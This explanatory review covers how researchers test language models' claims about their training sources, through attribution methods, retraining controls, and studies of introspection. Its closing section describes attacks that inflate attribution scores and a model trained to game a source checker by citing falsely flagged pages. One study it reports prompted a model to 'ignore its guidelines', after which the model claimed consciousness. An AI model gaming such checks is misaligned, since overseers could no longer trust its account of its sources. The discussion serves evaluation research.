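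Two newer methods lose less. A layer's gradient is a grid of numbers with a lot of repeated structure, so LoRIF, the method Li and colleagues propose, can approximate a 128 × 128 grid by multiplying two lists of 128 numbers. It then stores 256 numbers instead of 16,384. On OLMo 3 7B, this shrank the index from 1,639 GB to 81 GB, while the tail-patch score fell only from 0.55 to 0.50.

Heo and colleagues keep the directions in which the curvature-corrected training gradients are largest. For each direction they store only a plus or minus sign, along with one scale per layer component. For a model with 32 billion parameters, this shrinks a gradient from 62.4 GB to 115.6 KB. On GPT-2, their method predicted retraining results better than rival compression methods that used 16 times as much storage.

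Neither paper shows that attribution can still find the source of a pretraining fact after compression. Li and colleagues tested their large models on fine-tuning data, with at most 3.8 million examples. For models larger than GPT-2, Heo and colleagues measured only how well their rankings matched EK-FAC's, so the compressed scores could repeat EK-FAC's mistakes and still rate well on that measure.

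#### Using a smaller model

Gradients from a small stand-in model take much less compute to calculate, but the small model may have learned differently from the same text. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of several sizes on ten different datasets to see whether the datasets that gave a small model a low loss did the same for a 760-million-parameter model.

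The small and large models mostly agreed, even when the small model had used 175 times less computing and was no better than chance at the task. Agreement was consistently high on four of six test sets but weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which ask for factual answers. A small model may therefore be least reliable for checking where a language model says it learned a fact.

The language-model experiments compared whole datasets, so they provide little evidence about single documents. Khaddaj and colleagues tested attribution itself only on image classifiers. On ImageNet, TRAK scores from a network a thousand times smaller predicted the large network's retraining results almost as well as the large network's own scores did, with correlations of 0.19 and 0.21, respectively.

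A small model may also be unable to state the fact. In Chang and colleagues' tests, a model with 154 million parameters got 16.3% of the facts right, and one with 8 billion got 32.4%. The small model therefore had no correct answer to trace for at least about half of the facts the large one got right.

#### Searching by similarity

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* explains that Guide Labs, the developer of Steerling-8B, uses similarity search as a proxy for influence because computing the inverse Hessian is intractable at this scale. The system had already calculated an embedding for each of 11 billion chunks of training text while labelling them with concepts, so building the index required no further passes through the data. Compression reduces each embedding from 4,096 bytes to 64.

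To trace an answer, the system averages the model's internal representations over a chunk of output. A small network then converts the average into the index's format, and the search returns the nearest training chunks. When Guide Labs used chunks from the index as queries, the search returned the right chunk in its top ten 96.8% of the time. This shows that compression did little to reduce the search's accuracy, but it doesn't test whether the chunks retrieved for an answer influenced that answer.

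### Who has the data and the weights?

Anyone can open Wikipedia and confirm that it gives Warsaw as Curie's birthplace. Other parts of the check require access that outsiders often don't have:

| Question | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|
| Does the article state the fact? | The article |
| Was the article in the training data? | The training data, or a complete index of it |
| How does the article's influence score compare with others? | The training data and the model's weights |
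| What would the model say without the article? | The training data, the training code and enough computing to retrain |

TracIn and SOURCE also need checkpoints from the training run, which developers rarely release. Outsiders can run most of these checks on fully open models such as OLMo. Many other models have downloadable weights but secret training data, so outsiders can score Wikipedia's article but can't tell whether the model trained on it. The leading commercial models usually come with neither weights nor data, so outsiders have to rely on the developer.

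Disclosure laws help only a little, because they require only summaries of the training data. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, though models released before then have until August 2027. The European Commission's template asks for the main datasets and, for text scraped from the web, the top 10% of domain names by amount of content, or fewer for smaller companies. California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires a high-level summary that includes the sources or owners of the datasets.

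Neither law requires a developer to publish the training data or list individual pages. A summary that names Wikipedia makes "I know this from Wikipedia" more plausible, but it can't show that the article on Curie was included. A website's absence from the list proves little, because the model may have trained on sites outside the top 10%.

### Proving a result without releasing the data

A developer could let outsiders verify some claims about its data without publishing all of it. One approach uses hashes, short fingerprints that change completely if a single character of a document changes. The developer hashes every document, combines the hashes in pairs until one remains, and publishes that one when training begins. It can later prove that an article belongs to the collection by revealing the article and a few other hashes (32 of them for a collection of 3.2 billion documents). If it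 sorted the hashes before combining them, it can also prove that a document is absent, but only that exact version, because a copy with one extra space would have a different hash.

This doesn't prove that the model trained on the collection, but Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a way to prove that in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The developer commits to a random seed in advance and gives a verifier the data, the code and a series of checkpoints. The verifier reruns selected stretches of training and compares the results with the checkpoints. It also tests whether each checkpoint fits its most recent training data unusually well, as a real one should. The verifier has to see the training data, so this method suits a regulator or auditor better than the public.

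An auditor could check attribution scores in a similar way by recalculating a random sample. If 1% of the scores were false, a sample of 300 would include at least one false score 95% of the time. But a developer that wanted to hide one newspaper article would need to falsify only one score, and a random sample would almost certainly miss it. The auditor would also have to recalculate the scores of the disputed documents.

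Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle remove the need for an auditor. These are cryptographic proofs that someone performed a stated calculation correctly on committed data, without revealing the data. Producing one takes far more computing than the calculation itself, which is a serious obstacle when the calculation already takes as much computing as training the model. The proof would also certify only the calculation, so a developer could prove that it had run TrackStar correctly even if TrackStar ranked the wrong page first.

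## How accurate are models' own statements about their training sources?

Anyone with enough computing power could ask a fully open model such as OLMo where it learned a set of facts, trace those facts through its pretraining data, and compare the results. No published study appears to have done this, so we don't know how often ordinary models are right when they say something like "I know this from Wikipedia."

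The closest result is in *CitePretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave GPT-4.1 three worked examples and had it answer questions from memory, citing documents by title. On questions about Wikipedia articles, 23.0% of its citations supported the attached claims. None counted as correct on questions about web pages and scientific papers.

The zero for web pages is not very informative, because Huang and colleagues had a language model write new titles for pages whose titles were missing or poor, and GPT-4.1 could not have learned those new titles. The papers had real titles, but a citation counted only if it named the paper the question came from. The 23.0% figure also measures support for the answer rather than influence on it, and OpenAI hasn't released GPT-4.1's training data.

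### Giving every document a name

Researchers can know the correct source in advance if they write its name into the training data. Khalifa and colleagues introduced this approach, called source-aware training, using 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each fact appeared in only one document, so the document that supported an answer was also the one the model learned it from. They continued pretraining TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on the documents and their identifiers. They then used half of the documents to fine-tune it to answer questions with citations, and tested it on the other half.

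The model could barely cite the test documents if the identifier appeared only once, at the start or end of each document. Khalifa and colleagues think it had linked the identifier to the document as a whole and not to the individual facts. When they repeated the identifier after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly, and its first-choice citation was right for 47.3% of those answers. But the repetition lengthened the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. Another method required less computation and also worked reasonably well. It put the identifier once at the end and trained the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it.

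The model also needed several copies of each document with the sentences in different orders. Repeating the facts in other documents improved its answers but not its citations.

Because the identifiers contained parts of surnames, the model might have guessed them from the questions. To test this, Khalifa and colleagues compared its top ten identifiers for 352,000 pairs of questions about people with the same surname. On average, only 8% of all the identifiers in a pair's two lists appeared in both. The researchers also tried random eight-digit identifiers, which can't be guessed from a question, and the model's first choice was still right 39.8% of the time. This is better evidence than the low overlap that the model had learned which document each fact came from.

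However, the model learns this link as a second fact. Besides "Curie was born in Warsaw", it learns that this sentence goes with document 53476421. It can produce the number without any access to how it learned the birthplace, and if the document had carried the wrong number, the model would presumably cite that instead.

### Citing real documents

Huang and colleagues extended the idea to about 390 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and invented documents, with titles as identifiers. They compared two ways of teaching the titles to Qwen-2.5 models. Passive Indexing only appends the title to each chunk of text. Active Indexing adds synthetic questions and answers. Some name a document and ask what it says, while others combine facts from several documents and cite their titles. The synthetic text was seven times as long as the original.

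The table gives citation precision, the share of citations that were correct, for the 7-billion-parameter model. All versions of Qwen were fine-tuned on how to cite and could cite only titles in the collection.

| Questions about | Qwen, no indexing | Passive Indexing | Active Indexing | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 20.0% | 24.1% | 30.9% | 23.0% |
| Web pages | 5.9% | 8.9% | 29.3% | 0.0% |
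| Scientific papers | 0.6% | 2.4% | 32.6% | 0.0% |
| Invented documents | 0.9% | 2.4% | 24.4% | not run |

Active Indexing's largest gain over Passive Indexing was 30.2 percentage points, on the scientific papers. Even so, for every kind of document, at least two-thirds of the citations were wrong. This may slightly overstate the error rate for the papers and invented documents, because a citation to another document that supported the answer counted as an error.

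In many of the errors, the model had learned the title but failed to use it. In a test on the invented documents, the model trained with Active Indexing named the right title 95.2% of the time when it was given the whole document, but only 54.2% of the time when it was given a question and its own answer. With Passive Indexing, training for more passes through the data raised the score for whole documents from 27.0% to 74.6%, while the score for the model's own answers fell from 7.8% to 6.0%.

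In the Wikipedia row, which is the closest to the Curie example, Qwen did nearly as well without indexing as with Passive Indexing. Huang and colleagues say this is because models memorize Wikipedia titles in pretraining and most of these titles are the name of the subject. A model that answers a question about Marie Curie can cite "Marie Curie" and will usually be right.

To find out how much guessing the title helped, the researchers ranked all 6,822 titles of the invented documents by their similarity to each question and answer. The correct title ranked 208th on average, so picking the most similar title would usually fail. A model trained only on these documents had a citation precision of 55.9% when the title was easiest to guess and 40.0% when it was hardest. The similarity ranking may underestimate how well a language model can guess, but guessing probably doesn't explain most of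 the correct citations.

A correct citation can still be wrong about where the model learned the fact. Without any training on the invented test documents, Qwen answered 24.2% of the questions about them correctly, compared with 31.9% after Active Indexing. The model may therefore have been able to give many of its correct answers anyway, from general knowledge or a lucky guess. For those answers, the cited document would support the answer but would not be where the model learned it.

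### Memory of training or recognition of the topic?

Naming a whole dataset is easier than naming a document. In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on five datasets, each with its own tag. The datasets covered invented authors, medical questions, common misconceptions, safety-related requests and hazardous scientific knowledge. If a prompt starts with a special marker, the model adds the tag of the responsible dataset to its answer.

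The table shows how often each method identified the right dataset, averaged over the five. The other methods sorted responses from models trained the same way but without tags.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own tags | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Separate classifier with 1 billion parameters | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| Longest shared word sequence (ROUGE-L) | 94.4% | 94.2% |
| BM25 | 58.0% | 57.2% |

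The classifier, a small Llama model that Mo and colleagues fine-tuned to sort text by dataset, did slightly better than the tags, even though it had no access to the larger model's parameters or internal states. A high score therefore doesn't require any memory of training. The five datasets cover such different topics that recognizing the topic is nearly enough.

Mo and colleagues kept the test questions out of the training data to check that the models could generalize. A tag therefore counts as correct if the question belongs to the named dataset, whether or not the model learned the answer from that dataset. A model could have learned the answer to a medical question from its pretraining data, and its medical tag would still count as correct.

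Mo and colleagues argue that the tags reflect real links between knowledge and its source. As evidence, they converted two datasets to multiple choice and told the models to answer with a single letter. The tags remained accurate, while the external methods' accuracy fell sharply, to near zero on the misconceptions. This shows that the tags don't depend on the style of the answer, but the model still reads the question, which reveals the topic. Mo and colleagues attribute the external methods' drop to how little there is to match in a single letter, which suggests that those methods relied mainly on the answer. A classifier that also read the question might have done as well as the tags.

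They also had a language model write new questions about the invented authors, and both models tagged every one correctly. That rules out memorized wording as the explanation, but only one dataset was about invented authors, so the models could have recognized it by topic alone.

A harder version used a separate tag for each of 199 invented authors, and the models' tags beat all the external methods. Recognizing the general topic can't explain this result. But if a question names the author, the model only needs to have learned which tag goes with that name, much as TinyLlama learned its document numbers.

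Testing whether a model remembers where it learned a fact, rather than guessing from the topic, requires training sources that are alike. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on six similar datasets about different named entities, one after another. A simple classifier reading the model's internal activations could tell early entities from late ones about 90% of the time, including entities the classifier had not been trained on. With further fine-tuning, the model could report the training stage of entities left out of that fine-tuning with about 80% accuracy. Differences in the model's confidence did not seem to explain the results.

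This is the best evidence that a model can retain some trace of its training history beyond what it could infer from a fact's topic. But the trace concerns when the model learned something, not which document it learned it from. It might help a model tell whether it learned a fact in pretraining or fine-tuning, but not whether the fact came from Wikipedia or a news site if both were mixed throughout pretraining.

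### Removing the source and asking again

*Cited but Unused* adopts its definitions of correct and faithful citations from earlier work. A citation is correct if the document supports the claim, and faithful if the document also influenced the claim. Scores for citations and tags measure something close to correctness. Testing faithfulness requires changing or removing the source, which is easy if the source is in the prompt.

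Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, gave models a question with a user's suggested answer and told them to end by naming what they had relied on. The researchers then asked the question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model adopted it and gave the same answer at most once in the four repeats. They counted it as non-influential if the model didn't adopt it, or gave the same answer in at least three of the repeats. They left out the cases in between.

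Each model's score was its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of influential suggestions it credited and the share of non-influential ones it did not credit. A model that always or never credits the suggestion scores 0.50. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them credited only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5.5 credited 55%, but also 23% of the non-influential ones, which gives (0.55 + 0.77) / 2 = 0.66.

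Zhou and colleagues then trained open models with a method called CREDIT, which keeps a model's own responses and replaces only the final line. The new line names the suggestion if removing it would have changed the answer, and reads "none" otherwise. This training raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.86. Training on the same lines in shuffled order left it at 0.50, so the model had learned more than the format.

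Part of the gain could come from a simple rule of crediting the suggestion whenever it matches the answer. This rule alone scores 0.76 to 0.89, because a model rarely gives a suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion influenced it. The rule is useless when every answer matches the suggestion, and on those cases alone, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B from 0.49 to 0.77. This improvement is smaller, but it is better evidence that the model's statements track influence.

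The skill of crediting sources carried over only partly to other kinds of information. A version of Qwen3-8B trained only on users' suggestions got worse at crediting the output of software tools, and its score fell from 0.72 to 0.53. Even training on four kinds of information hardly raised the score for notes in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions (from 0.62 to 0.63). If the skill doesn't reliably transfer from one part of a prompt to another, there is little reason to expect it to transfer to documents from pretraining.

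#### Why the same test is so expensive for training data

To test whether a suggestion in a prompt affected a model's answer, researchers can remove it and generate a few more answers. Testing a training document the same way requires another training run, which takes roughly three times as much computing per token as generating text. The 8-billion-parameter model that Chang and colleagues trained for TrackStar processed about 320 billion tokens, so retraining it once would take as much computing as generating about two billion answers of 500 tokens each.

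One run would not be enough either, because results vary with the random seed. A pretraining corpus also contains hundreds of millions of possible sources, whereas a prompt usually contains only a few.

Removing a single source has the same weakness in both settings. Information counts as non-influential if it only confirms what the model would have said anyway. Similarly, if forty pages give Curie's birthplace, removing any one of them can have almost no effect.

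#### What a report about the prompt depends on

Models seem to have some access to how they used a prompt. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four open models a one-sentence document and a factual question, then asked whether the answer came from the document or from the model's own knowledge. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token in a cache and uses them to produce later tokens. The researchers edited this cache after the model answered but before they asked about the source.

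Deleting or replacing the document's entries never changed the report, so the model was not simply rereading the document. The researchers then replaced the entries for the question and answer with those from another run that had the same wording but a different document. Every report changed to match the other run. The reports therefore depend on information that the model stores in these entries while it answers.

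It is less clear what the trace records. When given the document "The capital of France is Paris", the models answered "Paris" and reported that the answer came from the document. They also answered "Paris" when given an irrelevant document, so by Zhou and colleagues' test, the first document was non-influential and the report was wrong. The trace may show only that a document containing the answer was available. Afendulev and colleagues say that their experiments can't distinguish this from the models actually using the document.

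The cache holds only the current conversation, so this kind of access doesn't extend to pretraining. A model pretrained on Wikipedia's article about Curie has only whatever changes the article made to its parameters, with no cache entries from the article itself.

### Tracing what models say about themselves

A model's statement about where it learned a fact is also an output, so researchers could trace that statement to training data as well as the fact. Two studies have traced other statements that models make about themselves.

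In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) had models answer 4,817 questions and then give the probability that each answer was correct. For each question, they used BM25 to find ten pretraining examples that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for a probability and the model's reply. They did the same with the fine-tuning data, then compared gradients to estimate which examples had more influence on the model's stated confidence.

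If the model based its confidence on what it had read about the subject, the examples about the subject should score higher. They did in about 59% of the comparisons for OLMo 2 7B, but only 44% for OLMo 2 13B. Xia and colleagues suggest that the larger model may be imitating the way people express certainty.

The evidence for this is weak. When Xia and colleagues left the stated probability out of the calculation, the 44% became 43% and the 59% stayed the same. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could also mean that the scores mostly reflect the question and the request, and do little to explain why the model gave a particular number. They also didn't test the scores by retraining.

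*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traces statements about consciousness by counting phrases in the data from each stage of training. "As an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, an older pretraining corpus. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a newer one, and about 2,664 times per billion in the dialogues used to fine-tune OLMo 2.

A 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model also changed its behaviour at the same stage. Given the words "As an AI language model, I don't have", the pretrained model assigned a 0.1% probability to "feelings" as the next word. After fine-tuning on the dialogues, it assigned 25%. This comparison is stronger evidence than the phrase counts because it shows the same model before and after a known change in its training data. But it links the new behaviour only to a whole stage of training and doesn't show which dialogues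 caused it.

The finished model's statements also depended on how Šekrst asked. It denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies to a plain question, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human life in 24 of 25 replies.

Šekrst argues that a model's statement is evidence about its internal state only if the statement refers to the model and the state helped to produce it. Trained claims and denials of consciousness both fail this standard. By the second condition, "I know this from Wikipedia" is evidence of where the model learned a fact only if some trace of how it learned the fact helped to produce the statement.

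Both studies used Dolma in place of OLMo 2's actual pretraining data, and Šekrst acknowledges that Dolma is only an approximation. Šekrst's models also had at most 1.4 billion parameters and much less fine-tuning than a commercial chatbot, so the results may not hold for the models most people use.

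## How should a model's statement be tested against attribution results?

A full test of a statement such as "I know this from Wikipedia" has five steps. Researchers have tried most of them, but separately and for other purposes. The test needs more than one step because the statement implies both that the source supports the fact and that it influenced the model. Worledge and colleagues call these two kinds of claim corroborative and contributive. They give legal drafting as a case that needs both. Local law has to support the draft, whether or not the model trained on it, while influence shows which training documents the draft borrows from. The requirement for a source statement is stricter, because the same source must both support the fact and have influenced the model.

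### Five steps for one statement

The table shows how the test applies to a precise version of the Curie statement: "The model learned that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw partly from English Wikipedia's article about her."

| Step | Refutes it | Supports it | Decides nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the claim | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | The claim is too vague to rule anything out |
| 2. Look for the article in the training data | A complete index contains no version of it | The article is there (weak support) | The index is incomplete and has no match |
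| 3. Check that it states the fact | The training copy gives no birthplace, or a different one | The copy says Warsaw (weak support) | The copy only hints at Warsaw |
| 4. Estimate its influence | No result can do this alone, though a low score counts slightly against it | The article outscores nearly all comparable pages | Pages known not to be sources score just as high |
| 5. Retrain with and without it | The article makes "Warsaw" no likelier, even when no other page states the fact | "Warsaw" becomes less likely without it, and not without a comparable article | The change is no larger than the variation between runs |

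Specifying the claim includes deciding which part of the answer it covers. If the model had also given Curie's birth year and Nobel Prizes, each fact could have a different source. The investigator should write down the fact, the page and the relation between them before looking at the scores. Otherwise, they could interpret "Wikipedia" as whichever page scored best, whether that was the article on Curie, the article on Warsaw or a copy on another site. The word "partly" also matters, because so many pages state this fact.

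The second and third steps can refute the statement, but they can't do much to support it when the source is obvious. Suppose we think the statement has a 50% chance of being true, and are already 98% sure that the article is in the training data and says Warsaw. Confirming this raises the 50% only to 51% (0.50 divided by 0.98). Confirmation gives more support when the source is obscure. If a pamphlet had a 10% chance of being in the data and stating the fact, and a 5% chance of being the model's source, confirming that it is there and states the fact would raise the 5% to 50%.

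For the fourth step, an investigator could apply Sindlinger and colleagues' method by subtracting each page's score for the false answer, Kraków, from its score for the true answer, Warsaw. This should remove pages that only repeat the phrase "was born in". The subtraction was essential for two of the four grammatical patterns they studied. For facts, it produced much the same ranking as scoring the true answer alone, so it may add little in the Curie case.

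The fifth step needs a control, because deleting text can harm a model whatever its content. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining an English model on Persian text, and tested it in Persian on 500 facts, with five possible answers for each.

| Removed from the Persian text | Share of text removed | Correct answers |
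|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 46.6% |
| Random sentences that name none of the tested subjects or answers | 7.8% | 47.2% |
| Sentences that name both the subject and the answer | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| All sentences that name the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% |

Removing random sentences did not lower accuracy, so the 14-point drop in the last row came from the content of the removed sentences, not their number. Accuracy fell further, to 28.0%, when Oji and colleagues replaced the deleted sentences with neutral ones containing the same names. In the Curie case, the control could be a model trained without Wikipedia's article on another physicist.

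Several runs are necessary even with a fixed seed. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results when they repeated a stretch of training from the same starting point with the same data in the same order, which they attribute to splitting the work across processors. They also ran the experiment in reverse, moving documents that named both halves of a fact into an earlier stretch of training. The models learned more of those facts early. The equivalent for Curie is to remove every page that gives her birthplace and then put back only Wikipedia's article. Other pages then can't teach the model the same fact, but the test shows what the article can teach, which may be more than it taught in the original run.

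### Ruling out an easy guess

A model that answered "Wikipedia" every time would often be right about well-known facts. The investigator should therefore compare the named page with pages of similar length that state the same fact but that the model did not name, such as an article on Curie in another encyclopedia or a biography on the Nobel Prize website. If the model's choice of source carries no information, the named page has a 5% chance of outscoring all 19 pages in a set of 19. One success could easily be luck, but chance would produce only about five in a hundred statements, so thirty are unlikely to be luck.

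The similarity of the alternatives makes a large difference. Oji and colleagues tested their models once with random wrong answers and once with plausible ones, such as other Iranian cities for an Iranian's birthplace. They looked at facts about Persian subjects that the model knew in English, after removing every Persian sentence that named the subjects. The model got 55.2% of these facts right in Persian against random alternatives, but only 25.0% against plausible ones, where guessing would get 20%. The model can rule out Berlin from a Persian name alone, but the name doesn't help much in choosing between two Iranian cities. Similarly, Wikipedia's article on Curie should easily outscore a random web page, even if the model learned her birthplace somewhere else.

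Another useful comparison is an edited copy of the article with the birthplace removed, like the anti-documents that Li and colleagues wrote for their benchmark. If the copy scores as high as the original, the score reflects the topic and not the fact. Pages written after the model's training ended can also serve as a test, because they can't be sources and any that the method flags are errors. However, a new page could outscore the real source because the model hasn't fitted it.

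None of these comparisons shows that the model has access to where it learned the fact. To show that, its statement has to be more accurate than a guess by a second model that sees only the question and answer. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, make this part of their definition of introspection, under which a model introspects only if its method is more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same or less computation. They asked four models to write a sentence and then judge whether their temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choices are, was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after writing a sentence they had been told to make "crazy", and "low" after a factual one. They were no better at judging their own temperature than other models that saw the same prompt and sentence.

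Choosing the second model is difficult. A model may predict its own behaviour better than another model can simply because the two learned different things, so *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compares models with nearly identical knowledge. Researchers still disagree about the results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers were better for predicting their behaviour than explanations from other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answers. But those other models came from different families, so the result could reflect differences in knowledge. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that, in the tests it examined, a simple linear classifier that read only the input did as well as the models' own reports.

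For source statements, the model retrained without Wikipedia's article in the fifth step is an almost ideal second model. It has nearly the same knowledge as the original and differs mainly in where that knowledge came from. If it also answers "Warsaw" and adds "I know this from Wikipedia", the original model would probably have said the same without the article. This is good evidence that the statement is a guess, even if the article did influence the original answer.

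Without retraining, the investigator can choose questions that make guessing harder. Suppose the questions cover 200 facts from the training data, half of which appear in its Wikipedia text and half only elsewhere. Always answering "Wikipedia" would then score 50%. If the tested model scored 70% and the second model 68%, both would beat that rule, but the gap of four questions could easily be chance, so the scores would be no evidence that the tested model had access to anything the second model lacked.

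### How much should a hit count?

Error rates in benchmarks vary widely with the method and the task, but suppose an attribution method flags half of true source statements and 2% of false ones. Out of 1,000 statements, half of them true, it would flag 250 true ones and 10 false ones. Of the 260 flagged statements, 250 (96%) would be true. Of the 740 unflagged statements, 250 (34%) would be true.

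If the method instead flags 20% of false sources, it flags 100 false statements. A hit then raises the probability only to 250/350, or 71%, and a miss lowers it to 38%. The table adds results for two other starting probabilities.

| Probability before the check | After a hit, 2% false flags | After a miss, 2% false flags | After a hit, 20% false flags | After a miss, 20% false flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
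| 10% | 74% | 5% | 22% | 6% |
| 50% | 96% | 34% | 71% | 38% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 82% | 96% | 85% |

A miss, where the method doesn't flag the source the model named, is weak evidence against the model's statement because this method misses half of all true sources. For a miss to lower the probability that the statement is true from 50% to 10%, the method would have to flag about 89% of true sources, even if it flagged just 2% of non-sources.

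The false-flag rate has to be measured on pages like the one the model named. A method might flag 2% of random pages but 20% of pages about Curie, and a model asked about Curie will nearly always name a page about her, so 20% is the right figure to use. Testing only a few pages also leaves the rate uncertain. If a method flags one of 50 comparable pages known not to be sources, the best estimate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 10%. At that rate, a hit would raise a prior probability of 50% to 83% instead of 96%.

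### When two methods agree

Flags from two attribution methods are much stronger evidence that a page is a true source than a flag from one, but only if the methods make different mistakes. Suppose a page has a 50% chance of being a true source, and each method flags half of true sources and 20% of false ones. One flag raises the probability to 71%, and a second raises it to 86% if the methods' errors are independent. Now suppose both methods tend to flag pages that share words with the answer. When the first method has flagged a page, the second also flags it 90% of the time if the page is a true source and 80% of the time if it isn't. The second flag then raises the probability only from 71% to 74%.

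The model's statement can have the same bias, because Marie Curie's name in the question points both the model and BM25 to the article called "Marie Curie". The statement, the search result and the article would then all agree, even if the model had learned her birthplace from a history of Warsaw. The investigator can also create agreement by accident. OLMoTrace ranks documents by their similarity to the prompt and the whole response, so if the response includes "I know this from Wikipedia", pages containing the word "Wikipedia" rank higher. The search query should therefore leave out the source statement.

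Even methods of different types can make the same mistake. Schoenegger and Roth looked at which training examples several methods treated as similar. A gradient method, a method based on the model's internal states and an embedding method all tended to group refusals of unsafe requests with statements about the model's knowledge cutoff, although the topics are unrelated. Both are stock chatbot replies, which may explain the match. Someone tracing the statement "I know this from Wikipedia" could likewise find that all three methods agree on examples that share only a style.

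Combining methods that use different information can improve results. Li and colleagues added a score based on the model's internal activations to an embedding search. This put the right article in the top ten 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 37.3% for the best search baseline. Retraining is the most independent check because its errors come mainly from random variation between runs, not from similarities in wording.

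### Sentence, article, website or dataset?

Deng and colleagues list five levels at which researchers attribute behaviour to training data: tokens, concepts, individual examples, groups of examples and whole domains. A model's statement about its source could similarly name a sentence, an article, a website or a dataset.

When a model names a single sentence as its source, support is easiest to check because there is so little to read. But influence is hardest to detect for a source this small, because one sentence's effect is usually far smaller than the variation between training runs. Removing all of Wikipedia from the training data would have a larger effect and would also remove any repetition of the fact within the site. However, it would remove much other knowledge too, so the control would have to remove an equally large amount of similar text.

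The larger group makes the test easier only if it contains most of the pages that state the fact. If Wikipedia is the only site that gives an obscure scientist's birthplace, removing Wikipedia from the training data should leave the model unable to answer. Removing Wikipedia would not settle the Curie claim, because too many other sites list Warsaw as her birthplace.

Datasets are often the easiest sources to check, since a developer may have recorded which dataset each document came from, but they are also the easiest to guess. A guess among five equally likely datasets is right 20% of the time, compared with 1% for a guess among a hundred equally likely pages. If a model names the right dataset, that is therefore much weaker evidence that it has access to where it learned something than if it names the right page.

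### Manipulating the check

People have a reason to manipulate attribution scores when money or reputation depends on them. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) considered a developer that pays data providers whenever one of their examples ranks among the most influential for a test item. By making small changes to real data, a dishonest provider could raise its share of the payments to between 185% and 643% of what it would otherwise have been. The attack required only query access to an earlier version of the model. It made the examples more unusual, which raised their scores because many attribution methods score unusual examples highly. A publisher could try something similar to make its pages look like the source of more answers.

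Participants in shared training can also inflate their attribution scores. In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) studied institutions that train one model together while each keeps its data private. One participant added small batches of synthetic examples to its own training, mainly from categories that its real data lacked. Its share of the credit rose substantially and most of the others' shares fell, while the model remained about as accurate.

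The developer has the most control over attribution results because it trains the model. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, picked training images at random and adjusted the model to make each one the most influential in the training set. They succeeded for 64% to 88% of the images, depending on the dataset, while losing no more than 3 percentage points of accuracy. They also proved that, for some examples, no change to the model can produce the desired score. An auditor who recalculated the scores would find nothing wrong, because they are correct for the altered model, so the auditor would have to check the training itself. The models were simple linear classifiers using features from a larger network, so the result doesn't show that the attack is practical for a large language model.

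A developer could also make this check unreliable by accident, by rewarding the model whenever an attribution method confirms its source statement. Suppose 1,000 pages about Curie are not sources, and the method wrongly flags 2% of them. The model could then earn the reward by naming any of those 20 pages. If training teaches it to pick them, the 2% error rate no longer applies to its statements, and a confirmation is very weak evidence that the model named a real source. The CREDIT method largely avoids this problem by training models on measured effects instead of attribution scores, but measuring the effects of pretraining documents would take far too much compute.

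Keeping some checks out of training would help, especially retraining results and methods of a different type. An evaluator could also add two invented documents about the same person to the training data. One states her birthplace in words unlike those of the question. The other repeats the question's words and names the town, but doesn't state that she was born there. A word-matching checker would score the second document higher, so a model that cites it as its source has probably learned to satisfy the checker.
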